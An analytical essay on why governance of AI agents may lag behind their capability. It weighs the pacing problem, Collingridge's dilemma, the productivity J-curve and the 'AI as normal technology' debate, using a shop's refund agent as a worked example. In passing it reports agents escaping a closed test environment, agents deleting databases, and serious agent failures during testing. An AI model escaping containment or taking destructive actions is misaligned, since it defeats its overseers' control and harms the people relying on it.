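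It is harder to show that governance is improving more slowly than capability, because the two are measured in different units. METR measures capability in hours of human work, which can grow without limit, while Deloitte measures governance as the share of companies with a mature governance model, which can't exceed 100%. Even if every company adopted a mature model within a year, that share would rise less than fivefold from its 2025 level of 21%.

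A fairer comparison would count the same thing on both sides, such as pieces of work done and pieces of work checked. Figures from the software company that set out to double its output come close to this. Its pull requests tripled while the number that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold, so human checking fell behind. But automated review spread to most of them, so whether governance fell behind depends on how well automated review catches the faults that human reviewers would have found.

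Some controls, such as a refund limit built into the payment software, don't need to improve as agents do, provided the agent can't change them. The speed of improvement matters most for human review, because its cost rises with the number of cases, and for barriers that work only because agents aren't skilled enough to get past them. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier of this kind in July, when they escaped a closed test environment.

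The claim that organisations deploy agents regardless of reliability conflicts with evidence from the people who build agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 restricted their agents because the agents were unreliable.

But the restrictions are incomplete. *AI governance gap*, a news report on research by the security company Cequence, says that nearly every enterprise believes its agents are properly scoped, but only a third have verified it. Cequence sells protection for agents, but its finding fits with other evidence. For example, an AI leader told Deloitte that their organisation had no clear list of its AI tools, and a team can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. The premise is therefore too strong, but good evidence supports the weaker claim that many organisations deploy agents without checking that their limits work.

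Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further fact. Expected harm in a year is roughly:

$$H = N \times p \times (1-c) \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions agents take, $p$ is the chance that an action goes seriously wrong, $c$ is the share of those failures that controls stop, and $L$ is the average loss from the rest. Suppose agents take ten times as many actions as a year earlier, and controls stop 80% of failures where they used to stop 90%. If $p$ and $L$ stay the same, harm rises twentyfold. If better models cut $p$ to a twentieth and $L$ stays the same, harm doesn't change. The argument therefore requires evidence of the failure rate per action, which incident reports can't provide.

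Harm also accumulates only if it lasts. A wrong refund costs a shop money once, but an unnoticed security hole or a forgotten access key stays dangerous until someone finds it. A company that adds such faults faster than it removes them becomes more exposed even if its agents' failure rate is falling.

### Why law falls behind technology

The best-known explanation for the gap is the pacing problem, which predates today's agents. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems have outdated rules and others have no meaningful rules. Marchant also told ASU News that governments have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies raise other issues, such as privacy and autonomy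 (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018).

The European Union's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 fits this account. But slow legislation explains missing laws better than missing controls inside companies, since no law prevents them from listing their agents or testing a payment limit. Existing law can cover new technology without change, as it did when a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

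Marchant favours soft law, meaning standards and guidelines without legal force. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* concedes that it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". By 2026 several such frameworks were already available to organisations, including one written for agents. Many organisations still lacked basic controls, which suggests that a shortage of written guidance wasn't their main problem. If banks, which already have strict rules on record-keeping and approval, controlled their agents no better than lightly regulated companies do, that would be further evidence against the pacing problem as an explanation.

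Laws made faster might also be worse. The dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* calls the early lack of knowledge the "information problem". It warns that premature rules may regulate too much or too little, and that regulators may waste effort on a technology that comes to nothing.

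If a rule written in early 2025 had required a person to approve every action a coding agent took, it would have produced many approvals and little oversight, because Claude Code users came to approve nearly all such requests. A rule introduced later could be hard to apply, because a shop that has dismissed most of its support staff can't easily suspend its refund agent.

Collingridge's dilemma is weaker for software than for a motorway or a power station, because software is easier to change. Replit, for example, began separating development databases from production ones after a single well-publicised failure. If companies can usually add controls late at a modest cost, the dilemma explains little of the gap. Some controls, such as a backup that no agent can delete, are also worth having however agents develop.

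### Why organisations change slowly

A different explanation is that organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit much from a new technology. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case in 1990. When factories first adopted electricity, they often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. Narayanan puts the delay at about 40 years.

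The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies adopting a general-purpose technology have to invest in training and new procedures, which standard statistics mostly count as costs rather than assets. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, when companies benefit from investments that never appeared in the figures. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* also notes that productivity often drops when such a technology first arrives, and that the necessary skills spread more slowly than the invention.

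Suppose a shop's support staff settle 50,000 complaints in 10,000 hours, or five an hour. If they instead spend 1,000 of those hours writing down refund rules and building test cases for an agent, they settle only 45,000. Measured productivity falls to 4.5 an hour, although the staff work as well as before and the shop now owns a useful set of tests. If the agent later helps them settle 60,000 complaints in the same time, productivity rises to six an hour, partly because of this earlier work.

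The J-curve explains the delay better than it explains the hazard, though much governance work is part of the reorganisation it describes. But it is hard to test early, because a technology that doesn't work also produces costs without gains. The flat share of companies reporting profit from AI in McKinsey's survey is consistent with either a J-curve or a technology that doesn't work. If companies that had redesigned their work around agents were doing no better after several years than companies that hadn't, that would count against the J-curve.

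Competitive pressure explains why a company might deploy an agent before it has finished this work. If a rival halves the cost of handling refunds, a shop that waits for better controls may lose customers. If this explanation is right, controls should be weakest where competition is fiercest. OpenAI is in one of the world's most competitive industries, yet it twice paused some of its training in 2026. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because each pause followed a serious incident.

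Finally, agents become harder to test as they take on longer tasks, partly because timing people on the same work is expensive. Narayanan adds that general-purpose agents have to be tested separately in law, journalism and every other field that uses them, and that this doesn't scale. A company may therefore know less about an agent it wants to use for week-long projects than about one that answers emails.

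This explanation would be wrong if short, easy checks predicted failures on long tasks. Checking is already easy in some fields, such as formal mathematics.

### AI as normal technology

Some delay may show that institutions are doing their job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions decide what AI does to society, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor.

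Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only some of them. In high-stakes work, safety accounts for much of the limit. Their example, quoted in the AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, so a hospital would have been right to wait for outside evidence.

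A guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day without changing how those people work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. By this reasoning, the number of companies with an agent greatly overstates how much agents have changed them.

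Narayanan applied the argument to agents in July 2026. He said an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and being fully automated. A general-purpose agent doing high-stakes work therefore needs human supervision. He named reliability, connection to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge and regulation as the main barriers, and expected people to overcome them over decades.

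By November, he and his colleagues were putting more emphasis on reform. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and described existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They are equally critical of people who treat existing rules as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe.

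This account works best where institutions are strong. A hospital has regulators, professional codes and the threat of malpractice claims, so it has many reasons to go slowly. The founder of a small software company can give a coding agent full access to the customer database in an afternoon without anyone's approval. Several of the deleted databases belonged to people in roughly that position.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

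The AI Futures Project expects change to come much faster. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. In the group's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander argued that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption and that cautious hospitals will matter less. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said that most of this use had bypassed hospital management.

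Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures include mundane tasks like transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably counted different things. But if doctors do use ChatGPT without their hospital's knowledge, slow approval puts patients at risk, because the hospital can't monitor a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

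The AI Futures Project also argues that AI companies face few of the usual barriers because they know the tools well and operate under little regulation. Events in 2026 support this, since AI companies adopted agents unusually quickly and the most serious agent failures happened in their own tests and training. The group expects these companies to use superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for instance by helping governments cut red tape.

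Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to two views of how AI progresses. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor hold that progress depends on repeated feedback between research and everyday use. The refund agent is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because its developers learn about a shop's unwritten exceptions only when staff and customers run into them. The laboratory view fits programming and AI research better, since an AI company can try out an agent on its own work as soon as it finishes training the model.

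Critics in 2026 have concentrated on capability. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a blog post from September, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Another post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that some of the original essay's predictions are already false or soon will be, such as the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. It grants that reliability lags behind capability and that safety-critical fields adopt technology slowly, but argues that the original essay understates AI's impact.

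These criticisms would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what AI can do more than their view of how organisations change. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI begins to improve itself. But even an agent that could do every task in a shop would need someone to give it access to the payment system, and a court would still hold the shop responsible for the agent's promises.

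People who expect rapid progress in AI don't always expect instant adoption. In June 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that there was a 25% chance AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A commenter combined this with Alexander's separate estimate of how long companies would take to adopt it, and calculated a 1 in 16 chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. At the other end of the debate, the historian Lee Vinsel argued in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026) that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

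AI could shorten the delay more directly by doing some of the governance work. A model can draft test cases. It can also read every log and flag unusual refunds across 20,000 complaints a day, which no team of employees could do. This helps only if someone has measured what the model misses. A model from the same supplier as the agent may misread the same photographs. If companies approved agents faster without more failures afterwards, that would be good evidence that AI was shortening the delay.

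### Reliability, cost and data as rival explanations

Others agree that agents are spreading slowly but doubt that governance is the reason. When Pan and colleagues asked developers to rank their concerns, only 3% of those who answered put transparency and governance first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that poor reliability could be one of the reasons AI has not yet had rapid effects on the labour market.

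The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls economic diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that every job requires judgement and context that people learn as they work, and that these demands change from day to day, so developers can't automate a job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. If he is right, companies are holding back for a good reason, because agents can't yet learn the job, rather than because they are slow to adopt new technology. His essay is a year old, and agents now complete far longer tasks, but success on METR's self-contained tasks doesn't show that they can learn a job as they work.

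Costa argues almost the opposite, that the choice of model rarely decides whether a project succeeds because the leading models score so similarly on standard tests. Scattered data, access rights, security and cost matter more, in Costa's view. This is a reasonable conclusion about choosing a model, but similar scores don't show that the models are good enough. Two refund agents could both get 90% of cases right and both be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Costa accepts that model quality may matter more for very small organisations, which have simpler data and fewer rules to meet.

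Part of this dispute is about labels. A refund agent that gets one case in ten wrong needs many reviewers, while one that gets one in 100,000 wrong needs very few. A shop using the first agent might report in a survey that it lacks a review process, although a better agent would remove most of the need for one. Similarly, an agent can't follow a refund policy that nobody has written down, and a manager could call this either a data problem or a governance problem.

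A company could test whether reliability, governance or cost is limiting its use of agents by changing one at a time. It could give some teams a more reliable model with the same controls and running costs, give others better controls around the old model, and lower the price for a third group. If a group then uses agents for more work, the factor changed for that group was holding it back. The answer will probably differ between a coding team, whose tests catch many mistakes, and an insurance team that has to explain each decision to a regulator.

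### What heavy controls cost

Controls can also do harm by keeping people from using helpful systems. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such bans may leave people who can't afford a lawyer with no advice at all. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when a better system goes unused.

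If a shop handles 20,000 complaints a day, and its employees decide 3% of them wrongly where its agent would decide only 2% wrongly, the agent would make 200 fewer mistakes daily. Delaying the agent for six months while a committee debated a policy document would mean about 36,000 extra wrong decisions and leave the shop's customers worse off.

But the shop has to find out whether the agent is better. To have a good chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one, it would need to check about 3,800 of the agent's decisions and 3,800 of its employees'. At two minutes each, that is roughly 250 hours of work, or about four days for ten reviewers. Collecting the evidence therefore costs far less than the delay, and the shop can do it while employees still make the final decisions. This sample could still miss a very rare but expensive mistake, so the shop would also need a payment limit that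 the agent can't change.
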